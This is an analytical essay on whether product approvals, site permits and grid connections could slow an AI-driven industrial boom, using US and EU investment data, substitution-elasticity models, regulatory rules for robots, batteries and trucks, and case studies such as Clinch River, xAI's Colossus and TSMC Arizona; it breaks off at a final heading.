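Nuclear power's share of GDP can be no larger than that of the whole electricity sector. The sector made up between 1.2% and 1.7% of GDP in the years covered by DBnomics' *U.Value added by Industry as a Percentage of Gross Domestic Product*, which ends around 2022. Reactors generate a little under a fifth of American electricity, and the table uses the same fraction for their share of the sector's output. Investment in new reactors was close to zero in 2025, because the last one, at Vogtle in Georgia, had started up the year before.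 The two reactors built there cost more than $30 billion over about 11 years, but average yearly spending on them was less than 0.1% of current annual private investment.

Construction companies produced $1.34 trillion of output in 2025, according to BEA's *Value Added by Industry*. Private investors spent $2.06 trillion on structures, according to BEA's *Private fixed investment in structures*. These structures include homes, factories, power lines, pipelines, mines and wells. Most need some kind of permission, but the type varies, and some rural counties issue no building permits.

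The table leaves out about $1.1 trillion of government investment in things like roads, schools and weapons. The figures also predate BEA's annual revision, scheduled for September 2026, but such revisions seldom change shares this large by much.

The European Union looks similar. Construction makes up about 5.5% of its economic output, and structures make up about half of its fixed investment, public and private, compared with about two-fifths in the United States. Reactors generate nearly a quarter of the EU's electricity but account for only around half a percent of its economic output.

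### Why construction looks small in one column and large in the other

Construction's share of GDP counts only the value builders add to the materials they buy, so the steel in a warehouse counts as the steelmaker's output. Investment figures count the full price of the finished warehouse. Measured that way, private structures equal 6.7% of GDP, even though this figure leaves out repairs and public works, which count towards builders' output. Private investment is 18% of GDP, so private structures make up 38% of it.

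Trade explains most of the difference for aircraft. An airliner that Boeing sells abroad counts as American output but not as American investment. The reverse is true of an Airbus bought by an American airline.

Investment is the better measure for an industrial explosion, because the growth loop is capital building more capital. In Binder's model, structures make up about 49% of the capital that industry needs. They are only 38% of actual private investment, because BEA also counts software, research and other intellectual property. Without these, the share rises to 55%. If homes are also excluded, it falls to 35%.

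Faster growth would raise that last figure, so today's spending understates how much of a boom would depend on building. Structures typically lose 2% to 4% of their value a year and equipment loses 10% to 20%, so a slow-growing economy spends much of its investment on replacing equipment. Suppose an economy owns equal amounts of both, with structures wearing out at 3% a year and equipment at 15%. If it grows by 3% a year, structures take a quarter of its investment. At Binder's maximum growth rate of 0.79, they take 47%, because almost all investment goes into expanding the stock of both.

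Counting ordinary building permits raises the share of private investment that needs approval from about 4% to about 42%. Whether they should count as approval of new hardware depends on the question. They usually shouldn't if the question is whether regulators keep inventions off the market, since a steel warehouse isn't new. But a robot factory can't open without a building, even a conventional one, so for the growth loop the permit matters as much as any certificate.

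Most of the added permits, however, are approved quickly. If half of all new capital waited 45 days, the limit Texas sets for its cities, Binder's growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to about 0.75. Large plants that need environmental approval wait longer, but BEA's figures don't separate them from small projects such as sheds and kitchen extensions.

### Whether a small share can hold back the rest

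A product's share of spending can be a poor guide to its importance. The power sector makes up less than 2% of GDP, but hardly anything runs without it. Economists often describe such dependence with a "constant elasticity of substitution" function:

$$Y = \left[f\,x^{\rho} + (1-f)\,z^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $x$ is the quantity of goods that need approval and $z$ is the quantity of everything else. All three start at 1, and the goods that need approval start as a share $f$ of all inputs. The parameter $\rho$ describes how well one kind of input replaces the other. The two are poor substitutes when $\rho$ is negative, and they become poorer substitutes as it falls further.

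Now suppose regulators approve nothing more, so $x$ stays at 1 while $z$ grows without limit. With a negative $\rho$, the second term shrinks towards zero, and output approaches a ceiling:

$$Y_{\max} = f^{1/\rho}$$

If a tenth of inputs are frozen and $\rho$ is −1, output can rise at most 10-fold. Multiplying all other inputs by 10 raises output 5.3-fold, and multiplying them by 100 raises it 9.2-fold. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) uses a similar function for the tasks done by people and by machines, and output there also has an upper limit if the two are poor substitutes.

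Erdil and Besiroglu get a 100-fold increase from the same two numbers. Their model lets the economy move its inputs to the tasks that AI can't cheaply automate, as Binder does in his reply to the weak-link argument. The remaining 10% of tasks then get ten times as many workers, so the ceiling rises by another factor of ten, to

$$Y_{\max} = f^{(1-\rho)/\rho}$$

The lower ceiling applies when approval limits quantity. If a regulator can license only three reactors a year, extra engineers and steel won't produce a fourth. The higher ceiling applies when the regulator limits automation but lets companies hire more people, which a requirement for human inspectors might do.

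Even with the lower ceiling, growth could be explosive for several years. The next table shows the case where $\rho$ is −1 and all unregulated inputs grow by 120% a year, Binder's maximum.

| Share of inputs frozen | Highest possible output | Years of growth above 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 times the start | 7 |
| 4% | 25 times | 5 |
| 10% | 10 times | 4 |
| 49% | 2 times | 1 |

These figures somewhat overstate growth, because unregulated machines would not keep multiplying at full speed while total output slowed. Still, freezing 4% of inputs, about the share of private investment that goes to aircraft, reactors and medical equipment, would allow a boom of several years, while freezing all structures would end it almost at once.

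The results depend heavily on $\rho$. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates for capital and labour that imply values between −1.2 and −0.14. With a tenth of inputs frozen, −1.2 gives a ceiling of about 7 and −0.14 gives a ceiling of about 14 million, which is effectively no limit. Nobody has measured how well goods that need approval and goods that don't can replace each other, so these estimates are only a loose guide.

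A frozen good's share of spending rises as the rest of the economy grows. In the example with a ceiling of 10, it starts at 10%, reaches 53% when everything else has grown tenfold, and reaches 92% when everything else has grown 100-fold. Clancy expected something similar when he predicted that products AI made cheap would count for little in GDP. The rising share also means that the reward for finding a substitute, or for persuading a regulator to approve one more unit, increases as the economy nears the ceiling.

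The ceiling is permanent only if the frozen share stays the same. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's weak links with a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. Approval could work similarly. With $\rho$ at −1, halving the frozen share doubles the ceiling, so if approvals, exemptions and substitutes cut that share by 23% a year, the ceiling would rise by 30% a year.

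American investment in aircraft fell from $56.0 billion in 2018 to $29.4 billion in 2019, according to BEA, probably mostly because regulators grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019 and Boeing stopped delivering it. This was a small test of how a regulatory halt affects the economy, and GDP still grew by 2.6% that year. Airlines kept flying the aircraft they had, and an economy growing at that rate could wait a year for new ones. In an economy that doubled every year, the same pause would halve the number of aircraft relative to everything else.

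### Frozen designs and free quantities

The main objection to applying this formula to aircraft is that product certification doesn't fix how many are built. If demand for flights rises tenfold, a manufacturer can make ten times as many of an approved model.

Certification holds back improvement, but it doesn't cap output. Suppose a regulator delays an aircraft that could do the work of two existing ones at the same price. Airlines then need twice as many aircraft as they would with the new design. At 2025 levels of spending, the extra aircraft would cost about 0.7% of private investment, and airlines would also need more fuel and crew.

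More copies of existing designs can't always make up for a missing one. However many are built, ordinary airliners won't cross the Atlantic in three hours, and robots that can't handle cables won't wire a factory. The formula with a fixed $x$ fits these cases and site permits.

### Replacing what has to wait

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses the economist Pascual Restrepo's strict definition of a bottleneck. A task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that task, or the value of doing a little more of it, also grows without limit. The same definition applies to goods.

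Reactors are not a bottleneck by this definition, because factories can use electricity from gas or solar plants. When $\rho$ is above zero, meaning that two inputs replace each other easily, the formula gives no ceiling, and sources of electricity are close to that case. Solar panels and batteries have supplied most of the new generating capacity in the United States in recent years, and new reactors almost none. These replacements don't need nuclear licenses, but they still need local approval for their sites.

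Ships and trains can replace aircraft for most heavy goods. Aircraft carry less than 1% of world trade by weight but about a third by value, because they carry light, expensive goods such as electronics. At Binder's growth rate of 0.79, sending capital by sea for four weeks would lose about 6% of its value in forgone growth. That loss is tolerable, and companies would incur it only if they ran out of approved cargo aircraft. Railways are a worse substitute where the tracks don't yet exist, because a new line needs permission along its whole route, while a new air service can use existing airports.

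Passengers have few alternatives to flying, especially across oceans, and patients have no substitute for a heart valve that is awaiting approval. Delays in approving aircraft and medical devices would do people great harm and could lower measured output, but robot factories would not depend on passenger travel or medical devices.

Structures are the hardest to replace because existing buildings can support only limited growth. When Tesla set up an assembly line in a tent beside its California car factory in 2018, it needed a city permit even for the tent.

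### Growth while part of the work lags behind

*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's model of how fast an economy might grow while AI can do only part of the work. The model links spending on AI to the share of labour tasks that AI can do, and that share to output. The remaining tasks act as bottlenecks. The default $\rho$ is −0.65, which implies weaker bottlenecks than the −1 used above.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the model can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires automating about 50% to 70% of tasks. They had expected bottlenecks to matter more.

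Erdil and Besiroglu's formula helps explain the result. If 70% of tasks remain and $\rho$ is −0.65, the ceiling is about 2.5 times the starting output. An economy that took five years to reach it would grow by 20% a year. A partial bottleneck can therefore allow very fast growth for a while, even if it limits how much output can ultimately grow.

Potlogea and Ho also ran a version with three added obstacles: AI developers captured only part of the value of their research, investors were unsure how much AI could automate, and workers couldn't move to the tasks that still needed them. The last obstacle resembles the difference between the ceilings of 100 and 10. With all three, growth was 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, but still became explosive around full automation.

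If approval worked like the unautomated tasks in the GATE model, it would have to hold back roughly a third to a half of all work to keep growth below 30%. Aircraft, reactors and medical devices make up far less than that, but structures come close, at about half of industrial capital. The comparison is loose because people keep doing the unautomated tasks in GATE, whereas a factory without a permit produces nothing.

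GATE's dates and growth rates also deserve little trust. With default settings, the model predicts that the world would invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025 and that its economy would grow by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. The model leaves out productivity improvements unrelated to AI, which would raise growth. But it also leaves out robots and the slow spread of new technology, so an economy that had to build factories as well as computers would probably need more automation to reach the same growth rates.

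## Which steps in the robot, factory and energy loop need approval

Most machines in the growth loop can go on sale without official approval. American rules rely heavily on private laboratories, while European rules let most makers declare their own products compliant. Officials approve only a few products in advance, such as trucks in the European Union and electrical equipment for gassy mines in the United States.

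The table covers product rules, so its entries for buildings mostly refer to site permits. An "outside body" is an independent organisation, usually a private company, that an EU government has authorised to check products.

| Step | Main US rule and who checks | Main EU rule and who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Mining equipment | Mine safety rules: an official approves electrical equipment for gassy mines, but not most surface machines | Machinery Regulation: the maker. Explosive-atmospheres directive: an outside body for the riskiest equipment |
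| Smelters and chemical plant | State boiler and pressure-vessel laws: an inspector checks each vessel | Pressure Equipment Directive: an outside body for higher-risk equipment, otherwise the maker |
| Machine tools | Workplace electrical rules: a private laboratory | Machinery Regulation: the maker, with conditions for some hand-loaded machines |
| Industrial and humanoid robots | Workplace electrical rules: a private laboratory | Machinery Regulation: the maker, or an outside body if a learning system keeps people safe |
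| Chips | None for the chip; a private laboratory for most computers used at work | None for the chip; the maker for finished computers |
| Solar panels | National Electrical Code: a private laboratory | Low Voltage Directive: the maker |
| Batteries | Fire codes: a private laboratory | Batteries Regulation: the maker, on safety |
| Gas turbines | Clean Air Act: no design approval, but the site needs an air permit | Machinery Regulation: the maker |
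| Trucks | Vehicle safety standards: the maker. Clean Air Act: an official certifies engine emissions | Vehicle type-approval regulation: an official |
| Factory buildings | Building codes: site permits | National building rules: site permits |
| Data centres | Site permits, plus the rules for computers, batteries and diesel generators | The same |

Pressure vessels are unusual because someone inspects each one, so the number of inspections rises with output. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must also review a new chemical before a company can make it commercially. The legal deadline is 90 days, but reviews often take longer. An industrial boom might need these reviews if it depended on new materials, but not if it used familiar steel and plastics.

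### Machines and robots in Europe

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. By default, the maker assesses a machine's risks, designs it to reduce them and attaches the CE mark, which declares that the machine meets EU rules. A company that builds machines for its own use has the same duties. The regulation does not cover machines designed for temporary research use in laboratories, so a robot developer can test crude prototypes in a laboratory without the kind of licence that Dourado complained about for reactors.

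Makers of some riskier machines, including metal presses and plastics-moulding machines that people load or unload by hand, can assess their own products only if they follow recognised European standards. Otherwise an outside body must check the design. If robots do both the loading and unloading, the maker of one of these presses or moulding machines can always assess it without an outside body, so automation makes approval easier here.

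The rules are stricter for safety systems with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", which might include a vision system that keeps learning and stops a robot arm when a person comes near. An outside body must always check such a system, but need not check the rest of the robot. It can examine one design that the maker then copies, check each machine, or approve and audit the maker's quality system. The last option suits a company that changes its designs often.

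The regulation does not define "self-evolving", as the compliance vendor Cristal Standards (2025) points out. Most machine-learning systems learn during development and stay fixed once in use. If these also count as self-evolving, far more robots will need assessment by an outside body. Industry groups were worried enough about differing interpretations to ask for a delay (*Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions*, 2025).

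Makers can avoid the problem by letting the learning system run the work while a conventional sensor protects people, for example by cutting the power when someone enters the robot's area. This works for an arm bolted to the floor, but a walking humanoid may fall over if it loses power, so it is harder to make safe without software that controls its balance. A self-evolving machine must also keep to a "defined task and movement space", which fits poorly with a robot sold to do any job in any room.

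The European Commission can add machines to the list of those that an outside body must always check. One possible reason for adding a machine is uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology, which could easily apply to humanoid robots.

A law of July 2026 moved the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the EU's AI Act to the Machinery Regulation, according to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. EUROGIP, a French occupational safety organisation, expects that makers of robots and other machinery will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The Commission still has to write the new requirements, which should apply by August 2028, so robot makers do not yet know exactly what they must design for. A critic in Social Europe objects that AI increasingly performs safety functions whose failure could kill workers.

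### Electrical equipment in American workplaces

No American agency approves machine tools or factory robots. Instead, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates what equipment employers may use. OSHA states that most electric equipment used at work needs approval from a "nationally recognized testing laboratory", a private organisation that OSHA has vetted. OSHA (2013) confirmed in a letter that the electrical rules cover industrial machinery.

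OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions for NRTLs and NRTL Applicants* describes how products are certified. A manufacturer asks one or more laboratories for a price and a timetable. The laboratory it chooses tests the product, lets the manufacturer use its mark and later inspects production. OSHA gets involved only if an inspector finds unmarked equipment in a workplace, and it can then fine the employer. OSHA doesn't accept European CE marks. It has no authority over manufacturers, but they have their products certified because most of their customers are employers.

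If no laboratory handles a type of equipment, a public authority can inspect it instead. For custom-made equipment, the maker's own test data is enough. In the 2013 letter, OSHA limited this exception to one-of-a-kind equipment for a particular customer and excluded products made repeatedly for many customers. A company that built 10,000 identical robots for its own factories would fit neither description, but OSHA probably wouldn't accept the robots as custom-made, since it calls custom-made equipment "very rare".

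Private laboratories can expand more easily than the NRC, whose budget Congress sets each year. They charge for their work, and manufacturers can choose between them. But a laboratory may certify products only under the test standards for which OSHA has recognised it, and a new type of machine may have no suitable standard. OSHA must also review a new laboratory and allow 30 days for public comment before recognising it.

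### Trucks

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets American vehicle safety standards but does not approve vehicles. According to NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026), the maker must use "reasonable care" in certifying that a vehicle complies, and attaches a label saying so. The maker can register with NHTSA up to 30 days after production begins. If the vehicle is later found to break a standard or have a safety defect, the maker must notify owners and fix it, and may have to pay penalties.

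Makers can certify a vehicle without crash-testing it. According to SEMA, a trade association for car-parts makers, engineering analysis and computer simulation can provide a reasonable basis for certification. So a truck company with good simulations can use them straight away, whereas an aircraft company must persuade the FAA to accept them. Makers can also sell unusual designs. NHTSA (2020) confirmed that a maker need not design a vehicle so that the agency's own test procedures will work on it.

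Exhaust emissions are an exception to self-certification. Under a federal rule reproduced by J. J. Keller (2025), a new vehicle or engine subject to emission standards needs an EPA certificate before sale. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, including heavy trucks (*Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*, 2026). Limits on other pollutants remain, so new diesel trucks still need certificates.

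In the EU, by contrast, a national authority must approve each new type of truck. Neither system limits how many trucks of one type can be built. Much of both systems does not apply to vehicles that stay on private land. NHTSA, for example, regulates only vehicles made primarily for public roads, so it does not cover the giant trucks used inside mines.

### Batteries

American fire codes have recently become stricter about large batteries. The National Fire Protection Association, a private organisation, publishes the main standard, NFPA 855, which becomes binding when a state or city adopts it. The 2026 edition adds a large-scale fire test that covers the burning of an entire battery enclosure. The American Clean Power Association (2026), an industry group, calls this test "a major step up" from earlier ones. An approved laboratory must conduct or witness the test, and the fire must not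 spread to the next unit, according to Energy-Storage.news' *NFPA 855*.

The testing company UL Solutions expects battery makers to need time to redesign products that would fail. Its revised test method, which includes the large-scale fire, takes effect on 1 January 2027. CSA Group, another standards organisation, has proposed an amendment, published by the NFPA, that would also bring CSA's test protocol into the standard. Passing a laboratory test may not be enough for a particular project, because most installations must now meet broader requirements for hazard analysis and emergency planning, according to the engineering consultancy Exponent (2026).

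The new edition also covers iron-air batteries, according to Energy-Storage.news' *National Fire Protection Association releases NFPA 855 ESS safety standard, 2026 edition*. These batteries store energy by turning iron oxide into iron and back. Binder chose them for his design of a fast-growing solar power system because the iron ore costs almost nothing. Their inclusion gives officials a basis for accepting them, but it also means makers must meet the standard's requirements.

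### Which steps matter most for speed

Approval delays do the most harm where the economy is slowest at reproducing its equipment. Binder measures this with the payback time, how long a sector's equipment takes to produce enough output to replace itself, counting everything its suppliers use. If the payback time is $p$ years, the economy cannot grow faster than $1/p$ a year.

If every new piece of a sector's equipment also had to wait for approval before use, the fixed-delay equation would give a lower limit, with $1/p$ replacing $a$. The first two columns of figures come from Binder, and the last applies that equation to a one-year wait.

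| Sector | Payback time | Growth limit without a wait | Growth limit with a one-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity from solar panels | 1.6 years | 0.64 a year | 0.42 |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 9.0 | 1.7 |
| Electricity from today's mix of power plants | 30 days | 12 | 1.9 |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 13 | 1.9 |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 20 | 2.2 |
| Material-handling equipment | 17 days | 22 | 2.3 |
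| Computing | 10 days | 36 | 2.6 |

These figures assume that plants run almost nonstop and that nobody builds offices or other things only workers need. The whole economy could then grow at up to 1.15 a year with today's energy sources and 0.48 with solar power. Even with a one-year wait, only the limit for solar power falls below the economy's overall maximum.

The table understates the effect of delaying machine tools, because each limit counts only the machine tools needed to make more machine tools. A delay would hold up every other factory that uses them. Binder also warns that robots, vehicles and chips could be more restrictive than energy, since their supply chains are longer and harder to model.

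However, laboratories certify designs, so copies of an approved panel do not have to wait. The bigger danger is that approval delays a much better panel. Binder thinks a stripped-down solar power system with 1,000 kilometres of power lines and overnight storage could, in about ten days, generate as much energy as it took to build. Its panels are thin plastic films designed to last one year. Existing test standards assume that panels stay outdoors for decades, and some tests use repeated heating, cooling and damp to speed up ageing. A one-year panel might fail these tests even if it were safe for its whole working life, and the standards would have to change before laboratories could certify it.

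Gas turbines would avoid this problem for a while, since the sector that includes today's gas plants has a payback time of only a month. Their makers don't need official approval of the design in the United States or the EU. The harder approval to get is the air permit for each site.

Product approval could therefore hold up the loop at only a few steps:

- New solar panels and batteries in the United States, where an unfamiliar design may need both a laboratory test and a new standard.
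- Robots in the EU that use learning systems to protect people, if there are too few outside bodies able to assess them.
- New types of truck in the EU, although companies could keep buying approved models.
- Pressure vessels for smelters and chemical plants, if the number of inspectors grows more slowly than production.

Even a complete halt to new battery designs would have a limited effect, because companies could buy more of the approved batteries or run factories only in daylight. As a rough guide to the effect of shorter hours, Binder's estimate of the growth rate falls by a little under a third if plants keep today's working hours instead of running around the clock.

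### A robot factory with nobody inside

The table lists the product approvals needed by a hypothetical factory making robots in a desert. The factory runs on its own solar panels and batteries and has no connection to the public grid. Robots do all the work, including repairs, and trucks deliver the materials.

| Product | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels and power converters | Laboratory certification, where the local electrical code requires it | Maker's declaration |
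| Batteries | Laboratory certification and fire tests, where the local fire code requires them | Maker's declaration |
| Robots and machine tools | Laboratory certification, but only if the local code requires it | Maker's declaration |
| Computers | The same, plus a maker's declaration on radio interference | Maker's declaration |
| Wireless transmitters | Certificate from a private body acting for the communications regulator | Maker's declaration, if it follows the standards |
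| Compressed-air tanks | Inspector's approval of each tank in most states, with exceptions for small ones | Outside body for larger tanks |
| Fire doors, alarms and sprinklers | Laboratory certification under the building code | Outside body for most |
| Delivery trucks | Maker's declaration on safety; EPA certificate for combustion engines | Official type approval |

The owner can buy most of these products already approved. The robots themselves don't need official approval, and the owner can put an approved radio module in each one instead of seeking approval for a new module.

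In the United States, most worker-safety rules don't apply at a site where nobody works, because OSHA regulates employers and there are no employees to protect. They do apply if the owner sends in a technician, and at any staffed workplace that buys the robots. Local electrical codes apply even at an unstaffed site, because an electrical fire can damage property and endanger firefighters or neighbours. OSHA lets local governments decide how far to rely on laboratory certificates when enforcing these codes.

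The Machinery Regulation still applies to a European factory with no staff, but most of its detailed requirements apply only where the hazard they address exists. A robot with no operator needs no safe seat or comfortable controls. Its maker must still assess the risks, mark the machine and write instructions. The maker must also consider foreseeable abnormal situations, such as a person coming in to free a jammed machine, and the people who will dismantle it.

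The European Union's rule on learning safety systems may not apply to robots that work away from people. EU law defines risk in terms of injury or damage to health, so software that stops two robots from colliding in an empty building does not legally perform a safety function. If a locked gate cuts the power whenever a person enters, no learning system is needed to protect people. The European approval that looked hardest for humanoids would then apply mainly to those that work among people.

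Rules written for a building's occupants are harder to avoid. Building codes usually base the required number of exits on floor area and type of use, though an official may allow a lower occupant count. Without that permission, a factory with no workers could need exits and perhaps toilets that nobody would use. This would waste some materials but have little effect on growth. Binder estimates that removing everything built only for human workers raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year, but much of that gain comes from removing offices, which no building code would require in a robot factory. He assumes that removing bathrooms, locker rooms and parking from production buildings saves only 10%.

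### Certificates that the law does not require

Makers that self-certify may have less freedom than the law allows, because insurers, lenders and customers often want independent evidence. For example, high-voltage transformers fall outside the Machinery Regulation, but grid companies commonly refuse to buy one until it has passed a standard series of tests. Chipmakers often require an outside safety evaluation of new manufacturing equipment, and lenders to solar farms ask for durability tests beyond the legal minimum. SEMA also warns that a company whose product falls short of an industry standard may be sued, even if no regulation covers the product.

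These demands are real, but a private buyer can drop them once waiting becomes too expensive. At a 5% interest rate, a three-month wait for certification costs about 1% of a machine's value. In an economy growing at 0.79 a year, it costs 18%, because the machine could have been helping to build others. A buyer would then insist on a certificate only if it reduced expected losses by more than 18% of the machine's value. It probably wouldn't for a warehouse robot, but it could well do so for a chemical reactor that could destroy the whole plant.

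A company that makes robots for its own factories also has no customer to satisfy. If it funds expansion from profits and covers its own losses, it needs no lender and little insurance, though it may still have to insure against harm to others.

Caution from insurers and lenders would matter most early in a boom. Insurers set prices using past claims, and a new type of robot has none. A million robots would build up more than 80,000 robot-years of experience in a month, enough to reveal many rare faults but not the effects of ten years' wear. Early on, there would be fewer robots, more outside borrowing, and lenders who did not yet believe in growth of 0.79 a year. At ordinary interest rates, a three-month wait would seem to cost little, so these lenders would ask for the certificate.

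## Site permits compared with product certification

A company that equips a factory entirely with approved machines still needs a permit for the site and usually a power supply. For most parts of the growth loop, getting these takes longer than any product approval. But they don't always determine when a project finishes, because companies often start building before they have every permit and are then delayed by shortages of money, workers or equipment.

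### What a site needs

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they approve, fund or carry out a project. A factory on private land needs no such study if it needs no federal permit or money. NEPA has three levels of review. A categorical exclusion covers kinds of project that normally do little harm, and involves hardly any paperwork. An environmental assessment is a short study, and an environmental impact statement is a full study for projects with significant effects.

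Full environmental impact statements are slow but rare. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) reports a median of 26 months for those that agencies finished in 2024, down from 43 months in 2019. About 99% of environmental reviews are completed without one. Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026) found that 91% of energy projects and other federal energy decisions qualified for a categorical exclusion. A giant power plant is more likely to need a full statement than these percentages suggest, because large projects are the most likely to require one. Completion times also vary widely. Of the 1,903 statements that agencies finished between 2010 and 2024, 118 took a year or less and 15 took between 13 and 14 years.

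A city or county zones each piece of land for certain uses. A developer who wants to put industry on land that isn't zoned for it must ask for a change, usually at a public hearing. Elected officials can refuse simply because residents object.

A plant that will emit a lot of pollution also needs an air permit before construction. State and local agencies issue most of these under the federal Clean Air Act, which gives them a year to decide on the largest sources once the application is complete.

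Connecting a power plant to the grid takes longest. The developer joins a queue, and the grid operator studies what new equipment the grid would need and who should pay for it. The two sides then sign a connection agreement. The median time from request to agreement was well over three years in 2025, and plants took more than five years to start operating, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of a July 2026 report by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The previous edition, *Queued Up* (2025), gives 22 months from request to operation for plants built in 2008. The wait may now be shrinking. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) gives a median of 4.8 years for plants that started up in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5.

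The totals include construction and the time developers spend looking for customers and money, so the queue doesn't cause all of this delay. Most applicants give up. Of the capacity in applications filed between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was running by the end of 2025.

Factories and data centres use power instead of supplying it, so they apply to the local utility and don't appear in these figures. No national statistic covers how long they wait. In 2024 Dominion Energy, which serves the large cluster of data centres in northern Virginia, warned developers that the biggest new connections could take up to seven years.

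Some connections also need a new long-distance power line, which typically takes 10 to 14 years to permit and build. The builders of SunZia, a 550-mile line from New Mexico to Arizona, applied in 2008 to cross federal land and got final federal approval in 2023. They expected to need about three years. They had to satisfy federal agencies, two states, the military and many landowners, and one refusal could force a new route.

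### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The federal government has loosened environmental review considerably. In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that an agency has to study only the project under review, not others that might follow. Soraghan (2026) explains in *Mixed results for Trump's fossil energy permitting sprint* that the ruling also means a flawed impact statement may not be enough for a judge to cancel an approval. Agencies already win most NEPA cases. The National Association of Environmental Professionals counted 32 federal appeals decisions in 2025, of which agencies won 22 outright and lost three.

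In April 2025, the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, withdrew its government-wide rules for environmental review. It later made the repeal final, according to AP's *White House completes plan to curb bedrock environmental law*. Agencies now write their own procedures. According to the White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026), more than 60 have revised theirs or are doing so, and the government has adopted 195 categorical exclusions since January 2025. A separate new exclusion, for advanced reactors, had been used five times by June 2026.

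In 2023 Congress also set a two-year limit for impact statements. Since July 2025, a developer who pays 125% of the cost of the review gets a one-year limit instead, according to the *NEPA EIS Dashboard* (2026). On 19 November 2026 the Senate passed a much broader bill to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure (Geman, 2026, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*). The vote was 62 to 33 (Chastain, 2026, *Senate Passes Permitting Reform Bill, Sending It to the House*), but the House still has to approve the bill.

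Air permits have become a smaller obstacle too. In September 2025 the EPA told an Arizona air agency that a company could build the parts of a plant that don't emit air pollution before it had the permit for the parts that do.

It is too early to know how much time all this saves. Ted Boling, a lawyer who worked on permitting in the federal government for decades, told Soraghan that the subject was "very opaque". One of the few available figures is the time the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) takes to approve a gas pipeline after its staff finish the environmental documents, which fell from 178 days under President Biden to 102 days in 2025. A faster procedure does little for a developer whose project the government opposes, and the Trump administration has used its legal powers to block wind farms.

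The changes already in force don't affect local zoning and do little about the grid. FERC ordered grid operators in 2023 to reform their interconnection queues, and operators in California, Texas and much of the Midwest signed agreements for record amounts of capacity in 2025. Many are also adopting AI software to speed up their studies, according to the American Public Power Association. This should help with the calculations, but if the local wires are too small, someone still has to build bigger ones.

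### Three projects

The table divides three American projects into their main steps. All three are prominent and had strong political support, so ordinary projects may have had more trouble with permits.

| | Clinch River reactor, Tennessee | xAI's Colossus data centre, Memphis | TSMC's first factory in Arizona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product approval | 16 months, within the construction permit | None for the chips | None for the chips |
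| Site permission | 43 months for the early site permit | Existing building; air permit a year after the turbines arrived | About 11 months from announcement to start of construction |
| Grid connection | TVA owns the grid | About 11 months for 150 megawatts | Built alongside the factory |
| Construction | Not started | About 4 months | About 3½ years |
| What set the finishing date | Not finished; the longest gap was before TVA applied to build | Installing the computers | Construction, including permits along the way |

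#### Clinch River

TVA applied for its early site permit in May 2016, and the NRC granted it in December 2019. The environmental review took two years, from April 2017 to April 2019, according to the NRC's *Issued Early Site Permit*. The NRC assumed a plant of up to 800 megawatts, with features broad enough to cover several designs.

TVA then waited 65 months before applying for a construction permit. In that time it chose a design, formed a partnership with a Canadian utility to develop it and looked for ways to share the cost. The NRC had no construction application to review during those months, and it issued the permit 16 months after TVA applied.

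So the site took almost three times as long to approve as the reactor, but neither approval took as long as TVA's own preparations. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap between site and reactor, because the reactor's construction permit does not settle everything about the final design, and the NRC reviewed the site under slower procedures than it uses now. Its environmental review for the Kemmerer reactor, finished in October 2025, took 17 months (NRC).

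The early site permit still has value for later projects. According to World Nuclear News' *US regulator approves first SMR site licence*, the permit lasts 10 to 20 years and TVA can renew it. It also covers far more capacity than the single 300-megawatt reactor TVA now plans. TVA is still negotiating with its partners over who will pay to build that reactor.

#### Colossus

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced its Memphis data centre in June 2024 and had 100,000 chips running there by early September. It saved time by moving into an empty appliance factory on industrial land, which already had a building and suitable zoning.

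The local utility could at first supply only about 8 of the roughly 150 megawatts the computers needed, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers and ran the data centre on those. A new substation delivered the full 150 megawatts from the grid in May 2025. Without the turbines, much of the system would have sat idle for another eight months, twice as long as it took to build.

#### TSMC's Arizona factory

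TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced a factory in Phoenix in May 2020 and began construction in April 2021. In 2023 it delayed production by a year, blaming a shortage of workers skilled enough to install the equipment. Mass production began in late 2024.

Permission was still part of the problem. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, complained in early 2025 that every step of construction needed a permit, and that getting through them took at least twice as long as in Taiwan. Phoenix had few rules suited to such a plant, so by his account TSMC spent $35 million helping to write 18,000 of them. It's hard to say how much of the three and a half years this explains. TSMC's later factories in Phoenix ought to go faster because those rules now exist, which is a rare case of site permission getting easier with repetition.

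### The votes of 3 November 2026

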